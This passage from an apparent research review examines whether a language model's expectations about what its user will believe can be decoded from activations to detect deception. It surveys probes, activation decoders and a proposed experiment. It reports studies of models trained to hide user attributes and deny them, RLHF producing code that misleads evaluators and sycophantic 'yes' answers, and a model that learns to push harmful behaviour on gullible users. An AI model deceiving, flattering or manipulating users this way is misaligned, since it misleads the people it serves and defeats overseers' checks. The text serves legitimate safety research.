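Sahin and colleagues also examined the retrieval heads' attention. In false-belief stories, these heads attended mainly to the old location. Removing the divergence direction made them attend more to the current location, and adding it to true-belief stories made them attend more to the old one. The signal therefore appears to work as a pointer that determines whether later heads retrieve the old location or the current one.

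These simple tests used three story templates, a single change in each story, and only two possible answers, so the pointer could just be pushing the model toward the older answer. Models have struggled with more complicated plots. Sahin and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% on stories chosen for their difficulty. The study also doesn't rule out that other parts of the network deal only with beliefs.

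### What a divergence signal leaves out

A divergence signal may show an evaluator that someone's belief differs from reality without showing what that person believes. This limitation is easy to miss when an object can be in only two places, because anyone who is wrong about where it is must believe it is in the other place. Suppose instead that a pump's fault could be in the seal, the valve or the motor, and the repair assistant believes it is in the seal. The divergence signal could be the same whether the assistant expects the user to blame the valve or the motor.

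The signal may not convey how wrong the user is, either. Someone who slightly favors the valve might still give the seal a 40% chance, while someone certain about the valve might give it 1%. If the seal is the actual cause, the first person's surprisal on learning this would be 0.92 nats and the second's 4.61. Mariven's formula needs these values both with and without the output. If the user already blamed the valve, the signal would be active either way, so the evaluator couldn't tell whether the output had made the user's belief less accurate.

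An evaluator would have to find the content of a belief elsewhere. Steele and colleagues looked for it with prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found that a small part of the activations, which they call the value slot, holds the color. Copying it from a prompt with a different color changes the model's answer. But a slot found using questions about Anna's belief also controlled answers about reality, with 87% to 95% of its original effect in three models. The slot therefore holds a color but doesn't determine whether that color is the one Anna believes or the real one.

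A separate component, the router, selects which view to report. When Steele and colleagues copied it from a prompt about someone's belief about a different object in a different color, the model always switched from the cup's true color to the color Anna believed it was, and never gave the color from the other prompt. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B reduced its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero. Like the divergence signal, the router appears to direct the model to an answer without containing the answer itself.

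A readout would therefore need to recover the content of a belief and connect it to the right person. Even a very accurate probe can mislead us about how the model makes that connection. In one version of Qwen, a probe on the color word identified perfectly whether the word came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality. But changing the value slot at that same word did not separate the two views, so the part of the activations that controlled the answer did not depend on the distinction the probe found.

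### Dedicated belief representations or general tracking

The best case for a dedicated representation of other people's beliefs comes from *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which describes an AI system that designs and runs its own experiments on other models. The system told models that a character held a false belief, such as that the 2026 World Cup final was in Los Angeles instead of New Jersey, then asked either what the character believed or what was true. In Pythia-1B, a small open model, disabling a single attention head reduced accuracy on questions about the character's belief from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on questions about the truth stayed at 71%. Disabling three other heads reduced accuracy on the truth from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on the character's belief to 100%. Disabling random heads had little effect.

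So different heads support the two kinds of answer, but the first head may not be specific to beliefs. In the World Cup example, the prompt names only the character's answer, so a model could succeed by copying it. When Steele and colleagues asked what one person thinks another believes, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 94% if the prompt mentioned one possible answer and 28% if it mentioned two. To show that the head in Pythia deals with beliefs, researchers would need to check that disabling it doesn't also impair copying what the prompt says a photograph or document shows.

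The evidence for general tracking is broader. In the companion paper *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used sentences that give an object one color in reality and another in a painting, a dream, the past, a hypothetical situation or someone's belief. They identified the activations that control which color a model reports for one kind of context, and found that the same activations also control it for the others. This held in three model families, and the results for belief were not distinctive.

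Human brains seem to work differently. As Sahin and colleagues explain, the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs. Its activity also reflects what the other person thinks, whether or not it is true. The divergence heads in Qwen respond to both beliefs and photographs, and mainly indicate whether they are out of date.

General tracking is therefore the better explanation of how these models pass simple false-belief tests, but a model that uses it can still represent beliefs. A general mechanism that returns Elm Avenue for Alice and Juniper Lane for the truck's owner has represented what each of them thinks, at least for the purpose of answering the question. A definition of deception doesn't require the mechanism to be used only for representing minds.

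Sharing the machinery creates a risk of false alarms. Suppose a repair assistant reads an old service log that lists the pump as in good condition, but the user knows it is faulty. A readout trained on divergence might react to the log, and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the user has a false belief. Researchers could check for this by testing the readout on outdated photographs, maps and documents as well as on people.

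Networks can keep separate representations of different agents when this helps with prediction. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on sequences produced by two simple programs that responded to each other. The networks represented each program's hidden state in a separate part of their activations, and in the main example the researchers could change one representation without changing the other. These representations were the network's own beliefs about the programs. The programs had no beliefs about the world for the network to represent, so the experiment supports the idea that networks can model agents separately, but not that they model what each agent thinks.

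### From story characters to users

Users differ from Sally and Noor in a way that matters for the definition, because a story usually says what its characters saw, whereas a chatbot has to infer a user's beliefs from a few messages. A customer who assumes that a pump is sound may never say so. The chatbot may then have no earlier word to look back to, unlike with "beer" or "Elm Avenue," and would have to supply the belief from its general knowledge of people.

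Real cases also differ in where the system's own belief comes from. In most of these experiments, the story states what is true, and a model can repeat that without having a view of its own. The system's belief about a real pump may depend on evidence it has weighed and facts it learned in training. Wang and colleagues come closer to this by setting a character's belief against the model's knowledge of the world, but they still tell the model what the character believes.

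Models can have trouble with users' beliefs even when users state them. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* describes a test of 24 language models on 13,000 questions, in which all of them had systematic trouble with false statements that began "I believe that." Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that models do not reliably acknowledge users' incorrect beliefs. A model that answers with the facts when asked what the user believes makes the same mistake as a young child in the Sally task. But its answers alone don show whether it failed to represent the belief, or represented it correctly and corrected the user because its training rewarded accuracy.

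Users don't usually ask a chatbot what they believe. *BASIS* (2026) found that models generally gave better solutions when they explicitly considered the user's mental state, and suggests that just asking for a solution may not make them use what they can infer about it. The mechanism a model uses to answer a question about Sally's beliefs might therefore be inactive while it writes an ordinary reply. Van Duijn and colleagues propose testing this by altering a model's representation of another player's beliefs during a game such as Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players must consider what the others know. They knew of no one who had done this.

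The definition also requires the system to predict what the user will believe after reading its reply. In the food truck story, the event that makes Alice's belief false has already happened when the model answers. In a conversation, that event would be the system's own reply, which the user hasn't read yet. A decoder that works on real users' current beliefs would still have to recover this prediction. What the user will believe depends partly on how far they trust the system, which is a belief about the system itself. Sahin and colleagues did not test whether the divergence heads handle such nested beliefs, or beliefs that change repeatedly as someone receives new messages.

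## Can a system's model of its actual user be read out and checked?

Researchers can already read some of a chatbot's assumptions about its user, such as gender or country, from its activations. But the definition of deception requires knowing what the chatbot expects the user to believe after reading a reply, which published tests don't measure. Checking a readout of that expectation may also be harder than building one, because a survey of users can't show what the chatbot expected.

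### Reading who the user is

The first studies used probes. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues found directions in the activations of several open chatbots that correspond to inferences about the user. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) reports similar directions in four models with 1 to 24 billion parameters, even when users mentioned only names, occupations or preferences.

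It can be hard to tell what such a probe has detected. Viegas (2024), one of the researchers on the first study, gives the example of the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", which leads a probe for socioeconomic status to classify the user as wealthy. The chatbot may represent the user as rich, or the probe may only be detecting the word "Rolls-Royce," in which case it would also classify a novelist drafting dialogue as wealthy.

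Probes also have default readings, which they give even when a message reveals nothing about the user. In *What gives you away*, a probe put the probability that the user was male at 0.94 after a neutral message and at 0.50 after a message that mentioned being a "mum of three." The phrase changed the odds by a factor of about 16, as much as "dad of three" changed them in the other direction, but the 0.50 alone would suggest that the model had learned nothing. An evaluator therefore needs readings from both before and after a message.

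### A decoder trained on the system's own assumptions

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025), Choi, Huang and colleagues replaced the probe with a decoder, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. This technique, called LatentQA, dates from 2024. The decoder starts as a copy of the chatbot under study. It receives the chatbot's activations in place of a row of question marks, followed by a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?"

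To train it, Choi and colleagues at Transluce, an AI research organization, needed correct answers, which they took from the chatbot's behavior. A chatbot that sends someone to an office in Tokyo to renew a driver's license is assuming the person lives in Japan. The researchers call this assumption a revealed belief. They measured it by sampling several replies, having another model judge what each reply assumed, and averaging the resulting probabilities.

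They built the training data in three steps:

1. They listed 80 attributes, such as marital status and exercise frequency, with 3 to 20 possible values each.
2. They generated system prompts (background instructions to the chatbot) that disclosed a value, and user questions whose answers depended on it. One prompt described someone who exercises a few times a month, and the user then asked how many calories to eat per day.
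3. They kept an example only if the chatbot's replies revealed the intended value, and did so more strongly than without the system prompt. This removed cases where the chatbot was following a default, such as assuming that everyone is American.

This left 78,964 examples for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 109,514 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The decoder received activations only from the user's question, so it couldn't read the disclosure in the system prompt. The researchers also held back six attributes, including gender, age group and religious affiliation, to see whether the decoder could answer questions about attributes it had never trained on.

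The hardest test used PRISM, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The decoder for the smaller Llama matched users' actual gender 61% of the time, while asking the chatbot directly matched it 56% of the time. The decoder matched the chatbot's revealed belief 73% of the time, and it predicted that belief better than a linear probe trained on users' actual gender. A readout used to judge deception should match the system's belief more closely than the user's actual gender, because it should return what the system assumes even when the assumption is wrong.

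The 73% comes from favorable cases. To reveal which gender the chatbot assumed, the researchers asked it to write a Wikipedia infobox and an obituary for the user, and kept only the conversations in which both gave the same gender. They had to reject other prompts, such as a request for a story about the user, which almost always produced a female character regardless of who the user was.

Direct questions were competitive with the decoder on other tests. Multiple-choice questions often worked well with the smaller Llama, and even open-ended questions were better at identifying country, occupation and religion from synthetic self-descriptions than a decoder that had not been trained on those attributes. With the larger Llama, the decoder matched users' actual gender in only 47% of the PRISM conversations, compared with 26% for open-ended questions and 6% for multiple-choice questions. Choi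 and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable.

### Whether the decoder reads the system or guesses

A decoder can succeed without reading the system's user model, because it could reconstruct the conversation from the activations and report its own impression of the user. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) calls this shortcut text inversion and describes it as a major obstacle to evaluating decoders. It is especially hard to rule out when the decoder is a copy of the chatbot, because the copy will tend to make the same guesses and so match many revealed beliefs. A decoder that takes this shortcut is a listener model, and it will make errors when the chatbot has learned something about users that the copy has not.

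Choi and colleagues' causal edits help with this problem. In one experiment, they adjusted the activations until the decoder's answer changed, for example from Switzerland to Lebanon. They then put the altered activations back into the chatbot and checked whether it behaved as if the user were Lebanese. With a decoder that read every layer, it usually did. A decoder that read only a middle layer was about as accurate, but edits that changed its answer changed the chatbot's behavior much less. Another decoder, trained on the more general data from the original LatentQA work, read the synthetic self-descriptions almost perfectly but was worse for controlling the chatbot's behavior. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a decoder has found the features the system uses.

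In the other experiment, the researchers traced small groups of neurons that influenced which country the chatbot assumed: 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. Strengthening a group changed the chatbot's answers, and the decoders' answers changed with them, even though the decoders had never trained on such edits. The user's message stayed the same, so this is the best evidence that the decoders follow the system rather than the message. But Choi and colleagues say that passing these tests doesn't identify a single "true" representation of the user, which may not exist.

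### Later decoders

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a decoder whose evidence can be inspected. An encoder reduces the activations at each token to 16 active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768, and the decoder answers questions from those concepts alone. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't tailor the concepts to a particular answer. The researchers left gender and age out of the question-answering training. On these two attributes, the system matched a LatentQA decoder with access to the full activations once the encoder had trained on 36 million tokens.

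An auditor can look up which concepts supported an answer, but those concepts may not explain much. When a system prompt implied that the user was male, the relevant concepts included the token "Jeff" and the name "Luis." A list of 16 concepts may also be too short to record the system's model of the user's beliefs, which is more specific than a gender.

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes decoders trained on a broader mixture of about a million examples. The decoders answered questions about system prompts, classified text, and predicted the words before or after a set of activations. One test used versions of Google's Gemma 2 that other researchers had trained to assume a particular gender for the user, act on it, and deny knowing it when asked. The decoder identified the gender better than any earlier method that used the model's internals, although it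 had never trained on activations from these altered models.

This resembles the situation an evaluator would face with a deceptive system, since the model uses a fact about its user and won't reveal it. But it is easier in one respect, because each version of the model assumed one gender for all users. The oracle only had to recover a fixed fact from training, not an inference about a particular person.

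Bauer and colleagues found that oracles also give vague answers and invent details. They reduced both problems with better training data and activations from more layers. Asking repeatedly and checking for agreement also helps. On a task where the oracle had to name a secret word, 46.6% of single answers were correct. When the researchers accepted an answer only if at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3% of accepted answers were correct, but only 19.4% of the questions got an accepted answer. An evaluator who used this rule could trust most of the flags it produced but would have no verdict on most outputs.

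Another of their results shows why a readout needs well-calibrated probabilities. On a test for sycophancy, an oracle was right only half the time because it nearly always answered "No." Its underlying scores still separated sycophantic cases from others well (an area under the curve of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Those scores are good enough to rank outputs by how suspicious they are, but Mariven's formula needs the actual probabilities, which a good ranking doesn't provide.

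A decoder can be a different model from the system it reads. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes using one small Qwen model to interpret activations from several other models, including Llama and Gemma. The Qwen decoder recovered considerable information, though a copy of the model being read generally did better. An outside decoder is still useful as a second check because it is less likely to guess in the same ways as the system.

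### From attributes to predicted beliefs

All these tests of user models concern the user's attributes. Judging deception also requires the user's present beliefs and the beliefs the user will hold after a message.

An attribute such as gender or country has a few possible values and rarely changes during a conversation. To represent it, the system needs only a belief about the user. To represent what the user currently believes, such as how likely it is that a pump is sound, the system needs a belief about a belief. The user's belief comes in degrees, can change with every message, and may differ from the system's own. Choi and colleagues' definition of a user attribute includes knowledge of a particular fact, but they didn't test any attributes of that kind. The closest one they tested was religious affiliation, which is a category and not a probability assigned to a claim. Most of the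 relevant evidence on current beliefs is about characters in stories.

Inferring beliefs from attributes would rely on the evaluator's own theory of how users think, which the proposal was meant to avoid. For example, if a decoder shows that the chatbot represents its user as a novice, the evaluator would need to make assumptions about novices to infer that the chatbot expects this user to trust an inspection record.

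Predicted beliefs are harder still because the event that produces them hasn't happened yet. None of these decoders has been tested on them. The predictions that Shen and colleagues collected were stated in words after the conversations had ended. Bauer and colleagues' training data comes a little closer. They split a model's written reasoning in two and trained the oracle to answer questions about the second half using activations from the first. They designed the questions to be hard to answer from the text of the first half alone. Researchers could write similar questions about how the user will take the reply, but they would need to know the correct answers.

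Evaluators would also have to choose when to take the reading. Once the chatbot has drafted a reply, they can pause before sending it and use the decoder to read out what the chatbot predicts the user would believe after seeing it. This doesn't show whether the chatbot used that prediction in choosing what to write, which Mariven's definition requires.

### Standards for a readout of the user model

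*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for treating something inside a language model as a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Herrmann and Levinstein wrote them for a model's beliefs about the world, and each needs some adjustment for its beliefs about a user.

**Accuracy** means that the readout is usually right about things the model should know. Herrmann and Levinstein warn against relying on accuracy alone, because many other properties coincide with truth in a typical dataset. In earlier work, they tested a probe that was more than 80% accurate on common facts. Its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France."

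The equivalent test for a user model is a conversation in which any competent system would predict the user correctly. If a user writes "I'm certain the pump is fine," a readout that gives a 0.5 probability that the user believes the pump is fine is probably broken. But a readout that predicted the user's actual beliefs, rather than the system's model of them, would pass this test too, so researchers still need cases where the system misjudges its user in a known way.

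Herrmann and Levinstein considered judging a model's beliefs by whether they are reasonable given its evidence, but rejected this test because nobody can say what a model should conclude after reading much of the internet. The test is more practical for a system's model of its user. Almost all of a chatbot's information about a particular user comes from one conversation, which researchers can write themselves. If they include misleading evidence that the user is very trusting, a faithful readout should show that the system expects the user to be trusting. The system's general views about people still come from its training, so the test doesn't settle every case.

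**Coherence** means that the readout respects logic and doesn't change with the wording. For example, the probability that the user will think the pump is faulty and the probability that they won't should add up to one. This requirement applies to the system's predictions, not to the user's beliefs, because people hold contradictory beliefs and a good user model will sometimes predict that they do.

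A readout can also be checked for consistency over time. Before sending a message, the system predicts what the user will believe after reading it. That prediction should match the belief the system attributes to the user once they have read it, as long as the system has learned nothing else in between. This check takes little effort and doesn't require a survey. It can expose a bad readout, but passing it doesn't show that a readout is accurate, because the readout could be wrong in the same way both times.

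**Uniformity** means that the same method works across subjects. Choi and colleagues' success with held-back attributes is partial evidence of this. For predicted beliefs, one decoder should work whether the topic is pumps or pensions, whether the user is trusting or skeptical, and whether the user states the belief or only implies it.

**Use** means that the representation affects what the system does. To test this for an attribute such as the user's country, researchers can edit the country the system assumes and see whether its advice changes. If the system uses a predicted belief, editing the representation of that belief should change which message it sends when its success depends on what the user thinks.

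### When beliefs and actions come apart

Testing for use is difficult because a model may represent something and not act on it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured this with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through a small maze to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used probes to estimate where the model believed it was, and inferred how much it valued each position from the moves it made. The belief-action gap is the value the model gives up by not taking the best move according to its own beliefs:

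gap = max E[value of any available action] − E[value of the action taken]

Each average uses the probabilities that the probes recovered. Over 3,194 decisions, the gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to move immediately to 0.268 after it had reasoned, even though the probes found less certain beliefs after the reasoning. The model's greater consistency therefore did not come from more certain beliefs about the maze. These figures depend on a rough estimate of the model's values. With four options per move, that estimate correctly predicted only 45% of the model's later moves after reasoning and 29% before.

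An evaluator could apply the same calculation to a repair assistant. Suppose a readout shows that the assistant expects 90% of users to close their request after the inspection sentence and 20% to do so after a plain description of the fault. If the assistant sends the plain description, an evaluator who assumes its goal is to close requests will find a gap of 0.7. The readout may be wrong, the assistant may not be using its prediction, or it may value honesty. The gap shows that some part of the evaluator's account of the assistant is wrong, but it doesn't identify which part.

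An edit can also fail even if the model uses the activations being edited. Okcu and colleagues could predict from a stretch of activations how firmly the model had settled on a move. Changing those activations to favor a chosen move succeeded in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random change. Adding a sentence that endorsed the model's second choice worked far more often, and always when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7. The researchers don't conclude that the model ignores these activations, since other edits might have worked. The edit also tried to change which move the model chose, whereas the prediction was about how firmly it had settled on one.

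Probe accuracy also depended on when the activations were read. The model typically settled on its final move about halfway through its reasoning. Probes identified its exact position 35% of the time before the reasoning started and 13% of the time by the end. An evaluator who reads only the last few activations before a reply could therefore miss a prediction that had already influenced the reply.

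Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offer a way to check beliefs without using activations. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, and others for a decision or a bet. The researchers then tested whether one hidden number, z, could account for all the answers. For a yes-or-no decision, their model was

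logit Pr(yes) = α + β logit(z)

where logit is the logarithm of the odds, and α and β describe how the model responds to that question. They estimated z from some answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases in the right order. Weaker models were much less consistent.

Researchers could use this method for predicted beliefs by asking a chatbot how likely the user is to think the pump is faulty, whether to schedule a follow-up call, and whether to bet that the user will book a repair. If a single probability explains all three answers, researchers could compare it with the readout. They would have to put each question to a separate copy of the chatbot, branched from the same point in the conversation, because Smolin and Wilder found that models' beliefs change as they reason.

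### Why good test cases are scarce

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives three reasons why researchers still lack clearly labeled examples of honest and deceptive behavior.

Behavior can look strategic when it is only a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be misleading its owner, or may only have learned that whining opens doors. An observer could test this by seeing whether the dog changes its approach when the owner is clearly skeptical. Mariven's definition doesn't require a motive, which removes part of this problem, but researchers still have to show that the system predicted the effect on its listener and used that prediction.

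Role-play causes another problem. In one test, a model plays a secret service agent who knows about a security breach and tells the president that everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and voice, as if it were writing fiction. When the researchers asked it who had most likely written such prompts, it often answered "an AI safety researcher".

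The reply therefore has two listeners. The president in the story would come to believe something false, but the researcher invented the breach and won't be misled, so the reply is deceptive only toward the president. An evaluator has to specify whose beliefs the readout describes, because a decoder trained to report "the user's" beliefs could return either person's.

The remaining reason is that a prompt can change what a model believes, as when Gemini took on the identity of Qwen. A model's predictions about its user depend even more on the conversation.

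Smith and Chughtai also examine several ways around these problems. Researchers could take labels from a model's written reasoning when it openly plans to deceive, but a detector tested only on such cases might just be recognizing the language of deceit. They could also train a model on invented documents until it adopts a chosen belief. This training doesn't always work, particularly when the belief is implausible, so they would have to verify the implanted belief like any other. The training is most promising when the belief affects what the model does as well as what it says.

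### A decisive experiment

That last approach could supply the missing test cases, because it would let researchers decide in advance what a system expects of its users. They could train two versions of a repair assistant on different invented service manuals and customer studies. In one set, customers who hear that a pump "passed its last inspection" stop worrying, while in the other they become suspicious. Both versions would then have the same conversation with a user who starts at 0.5, about a pump that both consider 90% likely to be faulty.

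Suppose real users who read the sentence move to 0.6. The table shows what different readouts would return. The figure for the readout based on guessing from the text is invented.

| What the readout recovers | Version that expects reassurance | Version that expects suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| The system's predicted user belief | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| What real users come to believe | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The system's own belief | 0.9 | 0.9 |
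| A guess from the text alone | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The versions should differ only in a readout of the system's prediction, but their verdicts differ too. The version that expects reassurance raises the user's expected surprisal from 0.69 to 2.08 nats and is being deceptive. The version that expects suspicion lowers it to 0.36 nats and is being honest, even though both versions use the same words and have the same effect on real users.

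The decoder should start from the original model and never train on either altered version, as in Karvonen and colleagues' tests. It could then get information about the invented studies only from the activations. The researchers should also mix ordinary conversations into the training of both versions, because narrow training can leave traces that are unusually easy to read.

Before using the decoder, researchers would need to confirm that each version had adopted its expectation. They could do this with Smolin and Wilder's method, asking each version about follow-up calls and bets as well as asking directly for a probability. If the answers don't fit a single number close to 0.1 or 0.8, the training has failed and researchers can't use the test to judge the decoder.

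The main measurement would compare the readout's error against the implanted expectation with its error against real users' beliefs and the system's own beliefs. The researchers should take readings before, during and after the drafting of the reply. They should also repeat the test on other subjects, such as boilers or insurance claims, without retraining the decoder. Some trials should use three possible faults, so that a signal showing only that the user is wrong can't be mistaken for a record of what the user believes.

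They could test whether the assistant uses the predicted belief by editing it from 0.1 to 0.8 and checking whether the assistant still sends the inspection sentence. An assistant that is trying to reassure the user should stop sending it, while the rule-following assistant described earlier should still send it. If the edit has the same effect on both, it has probably disturbed something other than the prediction.

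The researchers should also compare the decoder with simpler methods, such as asking the assistant what the user will think, or having it write the user's next message and checking what beliefs that message implies. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, having a model continue the user's turn was the best method that didn't use the model's internals. These methods may work as well as the decoder on a cooperative assistant, so the researchers should also train versions that act on an expectation of what the user will think but deny having it, like the Gemma models that concealed the user's gender.

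## Would a deceptive system keep an honest model of its user?

In the experiment just described, researchers know what the assistant expects of its users because they trained the expectation into it. They don't know this about a system that learned to deceive during ordinary training. Such a system may make no prediction about the user, or make one that no readout can recover. The main reason for optimism is that a deceiver gains nothing by misjudging its target, so the system might keep an honest model of its user even while deceiving them.

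"Honest" can mean three things here. A user model is accurate if it predicts people's beliefs well, used if its predictions affect which output the system chooses, and legible if a readout can recover those predictions. Mariven's definition can still apply when the user model is inaccurate, because the test is what the speaker expects. It doesn't apply if the system doesn't use its user model, and an evaluator can't apply it if the model is illegible.

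### The accuracy argument

A system that has to reassure both trusting and skeptical users must tell them apart, and it fails when it gets this wrong. Training that rewards success therefore favors accurate predictions about users and outputs that depend on those predictions. This gives no reason to expect that researchers can easily follow the computation, because the reward doesn't depend on that.

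Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a general result of this kind. Their agent acts in an environment with a finite number of states, where each action leads to the next state with a fixed probability. Its goals consist of sub-goals to complete in order, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. Suppose that for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then determine the probability P of any transition, with an error of at most

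√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

In the proof, an observer offers the agent either-or goals and notes which alternative it pursues. The same test could be run on a repair assistant whose inspection sentence leads 90% of users to close their requests. The observer would ask it to send the sentence to 20 users and to commit to either at most k of them closing their requests or more than k doing so. A competent assistant would choose "more than k" when k is 17 or less, and "at most k" when k is 18 or more. The switch would show that its choices depend on a probability of about 18 in 20, even if it never states one.

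With P = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is 0.063 for goals of depth 51 and 0.02 for goals of depth 501. Longer plans therefore require a more accurate model. The bound is less useful for rare events. At depth 51, the error for an event with a 1% probability could be 2 percentage points, so the agent might treat the event as impossible.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents they had trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error still fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

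If the user's beliefs are part of the environment, a system that can steer them through a long series of steps must encode how its messages change them. This supports the accuracy argument for a system such as a sales agent that works on the same customer for weeks, but gives it less support for an ordinary chatbot. Richens and colleagues' second theorem covers myopic agents, which pursue only goals that their next action can achieve. It shows that an optimal myopic agent's choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. A chatbot whose training rewards each reply separately is close to this case. It may learn that the inspection sentence gets the best response without encoding how often the sentence works.

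The first theorem also assumes that the agent observes the whole environment, but a chatbot can't observe what its user believes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose partly at random, as long as δ is below one-half. The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the agent's goals still refer to the hidden states. An agent that does well must therefore encode the hidden probabilities, although it may reach a goal without knowing it.

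However, if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent doesn't need to model the hidden parts of the world. Chatbot training usually rewards something visible, such as a user's rating, so a system could become very good at earning ratings without encoding what its users believe.

Even where the first theorem applies, it shows only that the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) contains a world model, not that the agent plans with it. The observer reconstructs the probability from many choices, and the agent need not calculate it to make any one of them.

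The reconstructed model also describes the real environment, but a definition of deception requires the agent's expectations. Richens and colleagues offer a variant that assumes the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, and the same procedure then recovers that model. In principle, an evaluator could use this variant to estimate, from choices alone, what the system predicts its user will believe. But the system would have to pursue a long list of artificial goals in good faith, and an evaluator can't assume a deceptive system would do that.

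### Misleading people without predicting them

A system that changes people's minds hasn't necessarily modeled them. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows nine facts about the proposals, four of which the target doesn't know. Revealing two particular facts would win the target over, but revealing everything would lead the target to choose a different proposal. The persuader therefore has to work out what the target knows and values.

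In one version, the target was a program that ignored rhetoric and always chose the proposal that best fit its assigned values. In the others, people played the target, with either assigned values or their own. The persuader was a person or o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The table shows how often each persuader succeeded when it could see the target's knowledge and values and when it could not.

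| Target | Knowledge and values | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Program | Shown | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People with assigned values | Shown | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own values | Shown | 94% | 54% |

When o3 had to discover the program's knowledge and values for itself, it did no better than a persuader revealing facts at random. But in the same condition it persuaded about half of the people with assigned values, and it asked them an average of only 0.4 questions per game about what they knew or wanted. Moore and colleagues calculated that the facts o3 revealed in those games would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time.

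The people may have made the task easier by volunteering information, or by accepting the persuader's choice when two proposals seemed equally good. Moore and colleagues also note that o3's failure with the program could reflect weak multi-step planning. The game measures persuasion more than deception, because the people with assigned values never ended up worse off than the program would have with the same information. But the results show that a general approach can work on many people without much knowledge of any one person. Later models may be better at finding out what a target thinks.

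Training can produce misleading outputs even when the reward doesn't involve a person. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people, or an automatic substitute for them, rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used it to train a model to write programs. Instead of using human ratings, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest of a set of automatic tests. Students with programming experience then judged 47.9% of the incorrect programs to be correct, up from 29.6% before the training, even though the model had barely improved at the task.

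The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read, and they often passed the simple tests the students wrote. The reward favored programs that fail only on unusual inputs, and people also have trouble spotting those faults. The model could therefore have learned to mislead its readers without predicting what they would think. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on full correctness instead, it misled people much less often, which suggests the flawed reward was the cause.

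The researchers didn't test whether the model represented its readers' beliefs. They did try a kind of probe that had almost perfectly detected flaws other researchers had deliberately trained a model to write, but it did little better than chance on their model. That kind of probe is trained on a model's answers to questions such as whether it is a helpful AI, so its failure doesn't show that the model made no predictions about its readers.

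In a later example, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a shopping assistant that users ask about a product feature, such as whether a phone supports 5G. The table shows how often one version, based on Llama-3-8b, said the product had the desired feature, before and after RLHF trained it to satisfy users.

| What the assistant's information showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
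|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

An assistant that says yes in most cases, whatever the facts, doesn't need to predict how a particular user will react.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence of sensitivity to individual users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, some users gave high ratings when the model encouraged harmful behavior such as drug use, and their background information hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to encourage their harmful behavior while giving the others appropriate advice.

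The model must have distinguished between users as it wrote. But it may only have learned to respond to certain cues. Williams and colleagues compare the behavior to a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers. A model can recognize a gullible user without predicting what that user will believe.

CICERO, the *Diplomacy* system, may have misled people in yet another way, by failing to predict its own behavior. On one account, its messages reflected its plans at the time, and it betrayed allies because its plans later changed. If it expected to keep a promise, the promise was honest under Mariven's definition. Training could still favor poor self-prediction if it made CICERO's promises more convincing.

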